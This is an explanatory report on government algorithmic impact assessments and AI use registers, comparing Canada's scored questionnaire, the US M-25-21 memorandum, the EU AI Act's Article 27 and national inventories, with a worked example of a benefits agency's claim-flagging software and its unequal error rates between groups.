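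Secrecy limits what readers can learn from other forms. The immigration department, or IRCC (2023), put one of its automation projects in level II with 52 points and stated that the rules "may not be disclosed to the public", to protect the integrity of the immigration system. That can be a good reason, since applicants could tailor their answers to known rules. But without seeing the rules, readers cannot check the department's claim that they are fair and match the legal criteria.

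The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat reported that stakeholders consulted for the third review had already asked it to improve the quality of assessments, make them easier to find, and strengthen oversight of automated decisions.

### For and against a single score

The score has advantages over the American method, in which an agency can decide a tool is not high-impact and give its reasons in two sentences. Every Canadian department answers the same questions, and the questionnaire calculates the level from the answers, so an official who wants a lower level must change a specific answer that the public can read. The questionnaire is also quick to complete. An older version of the Government of Canada's online form, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, which had around 80 questions, gives a minimum time of 35 minutes. The software is open source, and anyone can enter a hypothetical system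 to see how it would score. Publication also made it possible to find the weaknesses in the Employment Insurance form, which a confidential procedure would have kept hidden.

But a team could hardly consult its lawyers, privacy officials and clients in 35 minutes, let alone test for unequal error rates. Under the guidance, departments should involve lawyers, privacy officials and diversity specialists, and have documentary evidence ready if someone requests it. The secretariat oversees compliance. Even so, the department's own answers determine how much outside scrutiny the system gets. If the department rates every effect as minor and the system is placed in level I, the directive requires no peer review, so no independent expert has to check those ratings, and a system that was scored too low may never get a second opinion.

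Adding up the points causes a different problem, because a low score in one area can offset a high one in another. The impact questions are worth at most 52 of the 169 points. A system with the maximum on all of them, and on the type of decision, would have 60 points, or 36%. Those points alone would put it at level II, where the system may decide without a human. In practice it would also get points for its data and design, and 26 more would bring it to level III, where a human must make the decision. But whether a human must decide would then depend on things like how many databases the system uses, which have little to do with how badly it can hurt someone.

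A Canadian department running Robodebt would have received few risk points for its algorithm, because the averaging rule was easy to explain, did not learn and used structured data. The questionnaire does ask whether a project needs new legal authority, which Robodebt lacked. On the older form, answering "no" to a similar question about policy authority added nothing to the score. Officials who disregarded legal advice, as the Australian government did, could have answered "no" as well.

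A minimum level for certain answers would prevent the worst of this offsetting. For instance, the tool could place any system with a "very high" effect on rights in level III or above, regardless of its total score or mitigation. It could also treat unknown answers as high-risk until the department finds out. Neither change would help if a department simply chose "little to no impact", and a person harmed by that choice may have trouble challenging it. Mabkhout's article in the law journal *Lex Electronica* uses Canada's directive as an example of government instruments that guide officials but are not truly binding in law.

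## Writing an impact assessment under US and EU rules

Canadian departments fill in a questionnaire whose fixed answers add up to a score. The American and European rules have no score, and an agency writes most of the assessment in its own words. The result therefore depends heavily on who writes it, who reads it and whether anyone can send it back.

### The American requirements

Vought's memorandum, M-25-21, sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. An agency must:

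1. test the system before launch and plan how to reduce its risks
2. complete an impact assessment before launch and update it periodically
3. monitor the system in use for poor performance and harm
4. train the staff who operate it to interpret its output and act on it
5. provide human oversight, with a fail-safe when practicable
6. give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
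7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and take it into account.

The duty to complete an impact assessment before launch has no such qualifier, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive it. The assessment must cover seven items of its own:

- the system's purpose and expected benefit, compared with how the agency does the job now
- the quality of the data and its fitness for the purpose, including any information about legally protected groups
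- the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned measures against harms such as unlawful discrimination
- a schedule for reassessment, and a procedure for when the system changes significantly
- the direct costs and expected savings
- the comments of a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in developing the system
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

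The item on effects covers the consequences of both using and not using the AI, which is sensible because the existing procedure may be worse. In the item on reassessment, a "significant modification" includes a change in how or where the agency uses the software, even if the code stays the same.

The last two items determine how hard it is to get a bad proposal approved. The assessment must include the reviewer's comments, and the official who signs it must receive them but can disregard them. The memorandum tells agencies to let officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the programme's results. That person probably knows best how the system will be used, and also has the most to gain from launching it on time.

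The previous memorandum, M-24-10, had stricter fairness requirements. For AI that affected people's rights, it required agencies to check whether performance differed significantly between demographic groups and to reduce any discrimination they found. Agencies also had to consult affected communities, notify people about adverse decisions that used AI and, where practicable, let them choose a human instead. M-25-21 has no separate duty to compare groups and no general duty to notify individuals or let them opt out. Its seven minimum practices mention unlawful discrimination only once, as an example of a harm the assessment should address.

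M-24-10 required the impact assessment itself to cover three items: purpose and benefit, risks, and data. It also required agencies not to use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. M-25-21 instead requires them to stop using AI if they cannot properly mitigate the risks. It adds costs, the reassessment schedule and the signature to the assessment, and moves independent review into it. M-25-21 therefore provides a better record of who approved a system, but M-24-10 was more specific about what the agency had to find out first. Under M-24-10, the hypothetical benefits agency could hardly have avoided comparing its error rates for Group A and Group B. Under M-25-21, it has to decide for itself whether "potential impacts" on civil rights call for that comparison.

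### The European assessment

The EU's AI Act calls its version a fundamental rights impact assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the full current text of Article 27, which sets out the requirement. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry out the assessment before they first use a listed high-risk system. So must any business that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

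The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the supplier has disclosed
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including who is responsible and how people can complain.

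The agency must then send the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. There is a narrow exemption for systems that an authority has allowed into use for exceptional reasons such as public security. Article 27 doesn't require the regulator's approval, so an agency can launch the system once it has done the assessment and sent the notice. Still, someone outside the agency receives the document without having to ask for it. Under the 2026 amendments, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also get documentation through the regulator when they need it for their work.

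| | United States (M-25-21) | European Union (Article 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and costs | Required | Not required |
| Data quality | Required | No separate item |
| Effects on people | Privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | Specific risks of harm to each affected group |
| Response if harm occurs | Planned mitigation | Measures, responsible staff and complaints |
| Internal reviewer and signature | Required | Not required |
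| Who outside the agency receives it | The White House budget office, if it asks | The market surveillance authority |

European agencies often have to write a data protection impact assessment too, because EU data protection law requires one when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Under the 2024 version of the AI Act, the assessment required by the Act would "complement" the data protection assessment. The amended text lets an agency refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment or copy them in. This saves work where the two overlap, such as on what data the system uses and who could suffer from its misuse. But a data protection assessment that deals mainly with security and storage periods will not cover what happens to a family whose payments stop, so referring to it will not be enough.

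### Dates and templates

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, and the legislators adopted the postponement on 8 July 2026. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU said the delay was needed because technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were not in place on time.

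The amended Act requires public bodies to bring their older systems into line with its obligations by 2 August 2030. This makes it hard for an agency to argue that a system it launched in 2026 never needs an assessment on the grounds that Article 27 applies to the "first use" of a system. But a benefits agency could still run an old risk model for more than three and a half years from now without a written assessment of its effects on rights.

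The EU has not yet finalised its official template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. The Commission's AI Office has written a draft with input from the EU's fundamental rights agency, and it is open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* of 16 November 2026. The draft comes with a notice explaining who must carry out the assessment and when. Volunteers will test the draft on their own systems. Once the template is final, organisations will have to use it, and the Commission plans to offer it as an online tool. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked for public consultation on the template and for guidance on the method.

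Agencies that want to start earlier can use unofficial models. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces the origins of the duty and sets out elements for a template. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines the two European assessments in 64 pages. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that Catalonia's data protection authority has also released a free program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right. Such help is useful because many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically, according to *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), a report by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA).

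### Data quality: a weak answer and a strong one

Suppose the invented agency is about to launch its claims software, which flags 600 of 10,000 claims a month. On data quality, it could write:

> The software uses claim files and official tax records. This data is accurate, complete and regularly updated.

Every word of this could be true of the files and still miss the problem, which is how the software learned from them. A better answer would be:

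> The software learned from 360,000 past claims. Staff had investigated 6% of the claims in Group B and 3% of those in Group A. We do not know whether the remaining claims were correct, but the training data labels them all as correct. The data therefore exaggerates the risk in Group B. Tax records show only annual income, so they cannot show whether someone was out of work in a particular month. We will retrain the software on randomly selected claims that we investigate in full.

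In both groups, 4% of claims are overpaid, but staff checked 3% of Group A's claims and 6% of Group B's. If they had chosen those claims at random within each group, they would have found overpayments in 0.12% of all Group A's claims (4% of 3%) and 0.24% of all Group B's (4% of 6%). A program trained on those records would rate Group B as twice as risky, only because staff had checked its claims twice as often.

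A reviewer with access to the case records can check the strong answer by counting the investigations, and one who knows the benefit rules will see why annual income is a poor guide to a monthly payment. The weak answer is too general to check, because it could describe any software at any agency.

### Effects on rights: a weak answer and a strong one

On effects on rights, the agency could write:

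> The software does not use ethnicity or nationality. It detects overpayments equally well in both groups, and a caseworker makes every final decision. We expect no adverse effect on civil rights.

Alternatively:

> We ran the software on a past month's 10,000 claims and investigated the 600 it flagged, plus a random tenth of the rest. Among people whose payments were correct, it flagged 3.1% in Group A and 8.3% in Group B. Overpayment appears to be about equally common in both groups, so we cannot justify this gap. We will not launch the software until a new test shows that the rate in Group B is below 4%. We will keep paying people while we investigate them. The head of benefits will suspend the software if the gap returns.

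The first answer relies on the detection rate, the one measure on which the two groups are equal, but the evidence for that equality is weak. The random tenth contains 180 unflagged claims from Group B, and investigators would expect to find about four overpayments among them. Multiplying by ten gives 40, the true number of missed overpayments. But a count of four is also consistent with a true number anywhere from about 11 to 100, so the detection rate in Group B could be below 30% or close to 80%. A careful agency would report that range or check more of Group B's claims.

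The second answer requires 1,540 investigations, about two and a half months of the agency's normal work, before the software saves any. An agency could reasonably start with a smaller test if it acknowledged how little that test can rule out.

M-25-21's question about not using the AI calls for a comparison with the agency's current method. Suppose the agency now selects 600 claims at random each month. It finds about 24 overpayments and wrongly investigates 576 people, about 461 in Group A and 115 in Group B. The software does much better on both counts, finding 200 overpayments and wrongly flagging 400 people. But wrongful investigations in Group B rise from about 115 to 160. The official who signs the assessment needs both the totals, which show what the public gains, and the gap between the groups, without which the software would look like a clear success.

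To calculate any of these rates, an agency must know who belongs to which group. European agencies have often hesitated to process data about ethnicity or health for this. The European Union has now amended the AI Act to let organisations that use high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases, where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, such as anonymised records, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The amendment does not require users of a system to test for bias, so an agency that writes "we do not use ethnicity" may never have checked whether its system treats ethnic groups differently.

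### Judging a finished assessment

A reader who has never seen the software can still learn a lot from the impact assessment, most of all from whether it names a result that would have stopped the launch. The strong answer above names one, a false positive rate of 4% in Group B. Without such a limit, an agency can call any test result acceptable after seeing it.

If the agency signed the contract in March and the assessment in September, the assessment probably had little influence on which system it bought. A good assessment leads to visible changes, such as a dropped data source or an added safeguard, which a reader can look for by comparing an early draft with the final version, if both exist. An American assessment should include the reviewer's comments, and a reader can check whether the agency acted on them or explained why not. If an assessment has no comments and no changes, the system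 may be excellent, but it is more likely that nobody examined it closely.

The figures should have denominators. Software that is 94% accurate, for example, does worse than a program that never flags anybody, which would be right about 96% of the hypothetical agency's claims. The section on human oversight should state how many cases a caseworker handles in a day and how often caseworkers have disagreed with the software, because a human who makes the final decision may spend only five seconds on it.

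Neither list of required items requires the agency to identify the law that permits it to do what the software does. The data protection assessment covers the legal basis for using the data, which is separate from the legal basis for demanding money. After Robodebt, a careful reader would look for both legal bases.

### Harms, incentives and who can say no

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf and colleagues argue that an "impact" is a stand-in for a harm. People suffer harms, such as missing the rent because a payment has stopped. An institution cannot easily manage these one by one, so it chooses something it can measure and calls that the impact. In the claims example, that measure is the false positive rate, which counts a person whose file an official closes after a day the same as a person who loses a home. If the agency halved the rate but began suspending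 payments during investigations, its recorded impact would fall while the harm grew.

Metcalf and colleagues argue that somebody chooses the stand-in, and that the people who bear the harm should have a part in choosing it. They do not conclude that agencies should stop measuring. They also argue that an assessment produces accountability only if the agency must explain itself to a forum, a body that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. The American arrangement is weak by this standard. The budget office can ask for documents, but M-25-21 states that it creates no rights for the public, and it does not require agencies to publish their assessments. The European regulator is a better candidate for such a forum, though much depends on whether it reads what agencies send.

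In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), law professor Andrew Selbst examines the incentives of the people who write the assessments. Only the builders of a system know enough to assess it, so any rule must leave them a lot of discretion. Selbst expects companies to use it to limit their legal liability and protect profits. A government agency has no profits to protect, but it faces pressure from deadlines, budgets and ministers who have announced the project. Officials also know that a court or a newspaper may later find any serious risk they write down, so it is often safer for them to describe risks vaguely.

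Selbst nevertheless favours assessments. He says they have two purposes, to make developers consider harm early and to create records that policymakers can learn from. He thinks the second can succeed even when compliance is patchy. The Canadian Employment Insurance form partly supports this view, because its poor answers show where the questions need to be better.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, tried to solve some of these problems in *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare* (2022). It designed a procedure for developers who wanted access to a planned national collection of medical images. The developers would first write down the possible harms and benefits of their project, then discuss them with a panel of patients and members of the public and revise the document. A committee would consider the revised assessment when deciding whether to grant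 access, and the assessment would become public.

The design gives the committee power because it controls access to data the developers need. It also brings in outsiders while the project can still change. The remaining difficulties are recruiting and paying the panel, explaining the technology to it, and keeping the demands on applicants low enough that small companies can apply too. The arrangement is harder to copy in a benefits agency, which already holds the data and needs nobody's permission to use it. A finance ministry could approximate it by releasing money only after an outside panel had seen the assessment.

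### Can an assessment change a design?

Supporters reply that an assessment is most useful before anyone outside sees it. A team that has to write about wrongly flagged claimants in the first month can still choose different training data. If the team discovers the problem a year after launch, the repair is expensive and some people have been billed for debts they never owed. If this is right, an assessment could be worth doing even if no regulator reads it.

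The evidence is encouraging but limited. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) ran an experiment with 38 students in a university course on AI and society. The students worked in teams of three or four, each playing a machine learning scientist, product manager or user representative. Each team had one 80-minute online class to complete one of three existing templates: Canada's questionnaire, one from the US government's council of chief information officers, or Microsoft's. Half the teams assessed an imaginary general-purpose video chatbot, and the others assessed a version that would conduct first interviews with job applicants. The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise.

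Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and their excitement fell slightly. After the exercise, students raised issues that no one had listed before, such as job losses and the need for records that would allow an audit. More of them also proposed specific remedies instead of only naming problems.

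The most instructive result is that a template's wording can evidently draw attention to a risk. Five students listed stereotyping as a top concern afterwards, and all of them had used Microsoft's template. Several who used the American template worried about children, and it was the only one of the three that asked about them. A template can probably also draw attention away from the risks it leaves out, which is a good reason to watch what the AI Office includes in its final version.

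Johnson and Heidari call their findings preliminary and did not test them for statistical significance. Every student completed a template, so some of the shift may have come from an hour's discussion with classmates rather than from the template, though the stereotyping result is harder to explain this way. The students also criticised the templates' format and content and doubted how well the exercise could foresee and prevent harm. The main limitation is that there was no product, so the study could show that people thought of new safeguards but not that they would have built them under pressure from deadlines and managers.

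An older study, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), compared how the US Department of Homeland Security and the State Department carried out the same legal duty to assess privacy when each planned to put radio chips in travel documents. Homeland Security, which had a privacy office with its own expertise and standing, took the duty much more seriously. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that the early benefit is real where someone inside the agency has the knowledge and rank to insist on changes. FRA makes the broader claim that assessing fundamental rights leads to better-performing technology. To establish that, researchers would need to compare systems before and after assessment, or compare assessed systems with similar ones that nobody assessed.

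### When the agency buys the system

The argument about early changes is weakest for software that an agency buys. By the time the agency writes its assessment, the supplier has chosen the data, trained the model and sold it to other customers. Both M-25-21 and Article 27 require the assessment before the system is used rather than before the contract is signed, so an agency can comply fully by assessing a system it has already bought and cannot change. This is why Reisman and colleagues wanted agencies to assess systems before buying them.

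If the agency has no access to the code, model or data, Vought's memorandum requires it to test the system in other ways, for instance by submitting cases and observing the results, or by giving the supplier test data and getting the results back. With the second method, the supplier could train its software on the test data, which the memorandum elsewhere advises agencies to prevent. A simple precaution is to send the claims without the outcomes of the investigations and to use new claims each time.

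In Europe, an agency has to rely partly on what the supplier discloses, and in similar cases it may reuse the supplier's assessment. The supplier can describe the system's error rates, but it cannot know whether a particular agency stops payments on the day a claimant is flagged or waits for an investigator. That choice largely determines how a flag affects the claimant.

Some agencies will also adapt a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use, such as turning an office assistant into a program that ranks claims. The AI Act then treats the agency as the provider, with all the duties of a manufacturer. Under the 2026 amendments, the original supplier must help with documents, known limitations and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Suppliers have a strong incentive to include that restriction in their terms,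 so an agency should read the terms before adapting a tool.

The remedy is to do much of the assessment before the agency chooses a supplier. The invented agency could ask every bidder to score the same 10,000 past claims, with the outcomes withheld, and compare the false positive rates for each group. It could then write a maximum rate into the contract, along with the right to repeat the test and to end the contract without penalty if the software fails. M-25-21 mostly encourages, rather than requires, steps like these, including records of where the training data came from, tests in real conditions and terms that prevent dependence on one supplier. An agency that skips them can still write a thorough assessment, but if the results are bad, it may have to either use the system anyway or pay for one it cannot use.

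## Publishing the record in inventories and registers

US agencies do not have to publish their impact assessments, so the public is more likely to find a system in an inventory or register. These are published lists of the AI systems a government uses, with facts about each.

### What a useful entry contains

A claimant under investigation needs to know that the software exists, whether a person checks its results and where to complain. A researcher needs error rates and the earlier versions of the entry. A legislator will look for the law that permits the system and the official responsible for it, while another agency thinking of buying the same product will want the supplier's name. The invented benefits agency could give most of this in one paragraph:

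> Our own staff built Overpayment Check (number B-017), which has been in use since March. It scores 10,000 claims a month and sends 600 to investigators, who find that about 400 of them are correct. Among people whose payments are correct, it flags 3.1% in Group A and 8.3% in Group B. We keep paying people while we investigate, and anyone we investigate can ask the head of benefits for a review. This entry links to the legal authority, the full assessment, the test results and earlier versions of the entry.

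### What governments ask for

The American form is much longer but leaves out some of these facts. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, tells agencies to list AI they are developing, testing or using, or have recently retired. It exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most research. Agencies can report 20 common office uses, such as transcribing meetings, as a group unless a use is high-impact. For other systems, the form covers the purpose, outputs, data and supplier, and any demographic variables the model uses as inputs.

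If a high-impact system is fully deployed, the agency must also answer nine questions about safeguards, most of them multiple choice. An agency can state that it has completed an impact assessment, but the form has no field for the document or a link to it. It also has no fields for error rates, the number of people affected or the legal authority. The invented agency could truthfully answer that it had tested its software and that the model used no demographic variables, without disclosing the 8.3%. One question asks for a written account of the potential impacts, and a conscientious agency could include the figure there.

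If the law protects only some details of a system, the guidance requires the agency to publish the rest. It also bars agencies from withholding a system on the grounds that the public never deals with it directly, or to hide inefficiency, errors or violations of law.

Canadian departments publish their completed questionnaires in full, but the country's AI register, first released in November 2025, is a separate and much shorter list.

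Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing a system in detail. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than statute. The template has fields for the human's part in the decision, staff training, appeals, and summaries of any impact assessments or links to them. The Dutch algorithm register opened in December 2022 without a legal duty to contribute. It accepts software that only follows written rules, so a system like Australia's Robodebt could be listed, and it has a field for the system's legal basis. Both countries allow exceptions on grounds such as national security and criminal investigation.

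The EU's AI Act will require public authorities to register their use of most listed high-risk systems in a European database. Each entry must include summaries of the fundamental rights assessment and of any data protection assessment. But entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control systems do not include either summary, and only the Commission and certain national authorities can read them. These rules do not apply yet, so it is too early to judge how informative the summaries will be.

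### The American inventory for 2025

The consolidated US inventory for 2025 has 3,611 systems, of which agencies classified 445 as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of these, the Department of Justice 114 and Homeland Security 55. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reconstruction of the budget office's data file, gives the agencies' answers about safeguards for the 445:

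| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Agencies reported a completed impact assessment for 8% of their high-impact systems, monitoring for 9%, and a working appeal process for less than 4%. Nobody had to verify the agencies' answers before publication.

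Agencies had to answer these questions only for fully deployed systems, so a blank does not show that the agency skipped the work. At Veterans Affairs, well over 100 of the high-impact systems were not deployed. Across the whole inventory, agencies listed 1,040 systems as deployed, 1,479 as in development or acquisition, and 440 as in pilots.

The file is also out of date. The budget office last updated it on 14 April, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Veterans Affairs posted answers for its 90 deployed high-impact systems that month, but the file cannot include most of them. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* lists 115 high-impact systems for which agencies filled in the supplier field. Nearly all of these belong to other departments, and they account for 96 of the file's 128 answers about appeals. Adding the 90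 from Veterans Affairs would raise the number of systems with an answer to as many as 218, about half of the 445 in the file. The 445 also still include the two Microsoft tools that the Department of Energy reclassified in April.

*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the American research institution Brookings, reports that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards. This figure covers only systems in use, so systems not yet deployed cannot explain it. Brookings published the report on 15 April, so it too may have missed the update from Veterans Affairs.

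The record for 2024 looked much better. *AI in Action* (2024), from the federal Chief Information Officers Council, reports that by mid-December agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the systems they classified as affecting rights or safety. Agencies may well have published less about their assessments the next year, since they are unlikely to have abandoned most of them so quickly. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the Veterans Affairs entries for 2024 had described protections for veterans in more detail. Friedler acknowledged that the department might still be taking the same care, but was less confident of it without the published detail.

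### Two growth rates

GovExec reports that the number of systems grew by 105% in 2025, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the growth at nearly 70%. Both use a 2025 total of 3,611 systems, but they use different totals for 2024. The 2024 inventory listed 1,757 systems from 37 agencies when it was first released in December (FedScoop, 2024). More agencies then submitted their lists, and by 23 January 2025 the total in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) was 2,133 systems from 41 agencies. Growth was 106% from the first total and 69% from the second. The lower rate is better because it compares two nearly complete lists.

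Even the 69% increase overstates the growth in AI use. NASA's count rose from 18 systems to 425, mostly because it began to include research and development projects, and the agency told FedScoop that its actual use of AI had not changed much. Without NASA, the increase is 51%. Some of that comes from clearer reporting rules, though Brookings thinks use has also grown.

The number of high-impact systems has the same problem. MeriTalk's *Feds double AI use cases in 2024 to 1700* (2024) counted 227 systems affecting rights or safety in the first release, but the later version had 351. The 2025 total of 445 is therefore an increase of either 96% or 27%. Neither figure measures growth in the government's use of high-stakes AI, because the definition changed between the two years. Anyone searching the 2025 file also has to exclude 110 systems labelled "presumed high-impact" that agencies determined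 were not high-impact.

Following individual systems from year to year would avoid some of these difficulties, but each system needs a permanent number. The budget office requires such numbers but lets agencies remove them from their public lists. Brookings had to match systems across the two years by agency and name, and could match only a little over 1,000.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline for high-impact safeguards, which the budget office had announced a year earlier, and compared their statements with their published lists:

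| Agency | Its statement | Its updated list |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Fully compliant | One high-impact system, which removes personal information from documents |
| Veterans Affairs | Fully compliant | Answers for all 90 deployed high-impact systems |
| NASA | Safeguards in place for its one high-impact system | Monitoring still in progress and no completed independent review |
| State | No systems decommissioned | One high-impact pilot retired, and no information on appeals for two other systems |
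| Environmental Protection Agency | Still confirming the status of its systems | One deployed high-impact system without all the safeguards |
| General Services Administration | No systems terminated for non-compliance | No risk levels |

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither answered nor posted an update. The Small Business Administration (SBA) and two other agencies had found no high-impact systems. In September, the SBA's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

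The NASA entry is the most telling because the agency's own list contradicts its statement. The Veterans Affairs record looks much better. The department answered all nine questions for its systems, including ones that help read colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to development or retired them, so the requirements no longer applied to them. But a completed row shows only that the department answered, and a patient would still need the test results to know how often the software misses a tumour.

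Homeland Security posted its update in July, more than three months late, and filled in most of the missing information for its high-impact systems. FedScoop reported that Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had happened to those systems between April and July. The published entries don't show whether the department used the systems without the safeguards or had the safeguards in place and was slow to list them.

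One of the better entries is for a translation tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses in immigration interviews. Anex-Ries's colleague Tom Bowman praised the entry for naming the supplier, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. But the entry gave a start date of June 2025, and the list published in January 2026 had shown the tool as in development. The agency had used the tool in interviews for a year before the public list showed this.

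Homeland Security made the record harder to follow when it deleted the entry for AskTSA without explanation. The system had helped airport security staff sort and summarise customers' questions since December 2024. The budget office's guidance lets agencies remove systems that no longer belong on the list, but requires them to show a discontinued system as retired for one more year. Readers can't tell from the deletion alone whether AskTSA is still running.

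In the budget office's spring file, two Homeland Security agencies gave different answers about Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to photograph a person and search for a match in a database. Customs and Border Protection marked an appeal process as "not applicable", while Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which uses the app through Customs and Border Protection, marked one as in progress. The two agencies may use it in different circumstances, but someone whom officers wrongly identify would not know from these entries whether they could appeal.

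FedScoop found many of these changes by comparing old and new lists. Readers would not have to make these comparisons if agencies kept every version online with a dated note of what had changed. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) does part of this by giving dates for its files, though the spreadsheet is from May and the plain-data version of the same list is from April.

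### What Canada's register omits

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of a national register so far. It covers all 409 systems in the first edition of Canada's register. The team counted the answers in the structured fields, such as status and supplier, then coded the written descriptions using an existing framework for public-sector algorithms. They looked at what each entry included about the software, the procedures around it and the judgement of officials. One researcher did the first round of coding, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. They did not measure how often independent coders would agree, so the interpretations are less reliable than the counts.

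The entries come from 42 of the Canadian government's more than 200 organisations. About 44% of the systems were in development and 39% in use. Roughly a fifth used personal information, but another quarter of the entries did not specify their data. Departments had built 43% of the systems themselves and bought 38% from suppliers, most often Microsoft.

Government employees are the main users of 86% of the systems. Das and colleagues treat these as internal tools for efficiency, which is fair for a drafting assistant but can mislead for a system like the border agency's SSAName3, which employees use to flag travellers and goods as high-risk. SSAName3 draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so a traveller cannot learn from it whether a flag obliges an officer to search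 them or is only one factor the officer considers. A field for the people a system affects would be more useful here than one for its users.

The study found similar omissions throughout the register. Few entries described staff training, even for tools whose users must interpret probabilities. Some departments were frank about uncertainty. One labelled a legal research tool as a pilot and said it was still comparing the tool with ordinary work. Others wrote as if errors did not occur. One wrote that its system for checking identity documents for social insurance numbers works "when certain criteria are met", without explaining what happens to someone whose photograph is blurred.

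Some omissions involve whole systems. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a tool that critics have discussed widely. The immigration department has used it to process applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. The department may have left Chinook out or listed it under another name. An applicant who has read about Chinook in the news would not find it either way, so a register should include the names the public uses for a system.

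The study also cites an earlier count in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools had a published impact assessment. Many tools fall outside Canada's directive, so a missing assessment does not necessarily mean that a department broke the rules. The register would be more useful if each entry linked to the assessment or explained why none was required.

Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability" and could turn accountability into a compliance exercise. They studied the entries rather than the systems, so departments may train their staff well and review every flag without recording it. The form is probably partly to blame, because none of the fields the study describes covers training, human review or appeals. The British template has fields for all three. If the register added them, departments could still answer dishonestly, but they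 would have to leave a visible gap or write something that others could check.

### Secrecy

Police, suppliers and benefits agencies all have reasons to keep some facts out of a register. A suspect who knows which photo database investigators search may delete pictures from it. A supplier may lose business if competitors learn how its model works. If a benefits agency revealed that its software flags claims with round-number incomes, dishonest claimants would report A$1,013 instead of A$1,000.

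Agencies make different choices about disclosing very similar information. Immigration and Customs Enforcement entered "Law Enforcement Sensitive" instead of a supplier's name for four uses of facial recognition, including investigations of child sexual abuse. The US Marshals Service, which hunts fugitives, named Clearview AI as its supplier of facial recognition. The FBI attributed three licence-plate readers to an "AI Service Provider", while Immigration and Customs Enforcement named Motorola as the supplier of its own. Some of these differences may have operational reasons. But an agency that withholds information as too sensitive when another police agency publishes it should have to explain how its case is different.

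Trade secrecy is a weak reason for hiding a supplier's name, because the name reveals nothing about how the product works. NY Open Data's *NYS AI Systems Inventory* covers New York State's AI systems that directly affect the public, and it includes the vendor and product. Secrecy is easier to defend for source code and model weights, but most readers of a register don't need either.

The concern about gaming applies mainly to the inputs and the threshold. Dishonest claimants gain nothing from knowing that 400 of the 600 people flagged each month were paid correctly, or how to request a review. The detection rate might help them a little, since learning that the software misses half of all overpayments could encourage some people to risk a false claim. The agency could give that figure only to auditors and still publish the false positive rates for both groups.

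Secrecy is harder to check when an agency leaves a system out of its inventory entirely. AI Analytics counted 24 withheld entries in the American inventory, but that count covers only systems that agencies listed without details. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the Justice Department acknowledged its inventory was incomplete because of legal and policy restrictions on sharing information. FedScoop noted that the FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon's image recognition software, was in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 list. The lists do not show whether the FBI stopped using it.

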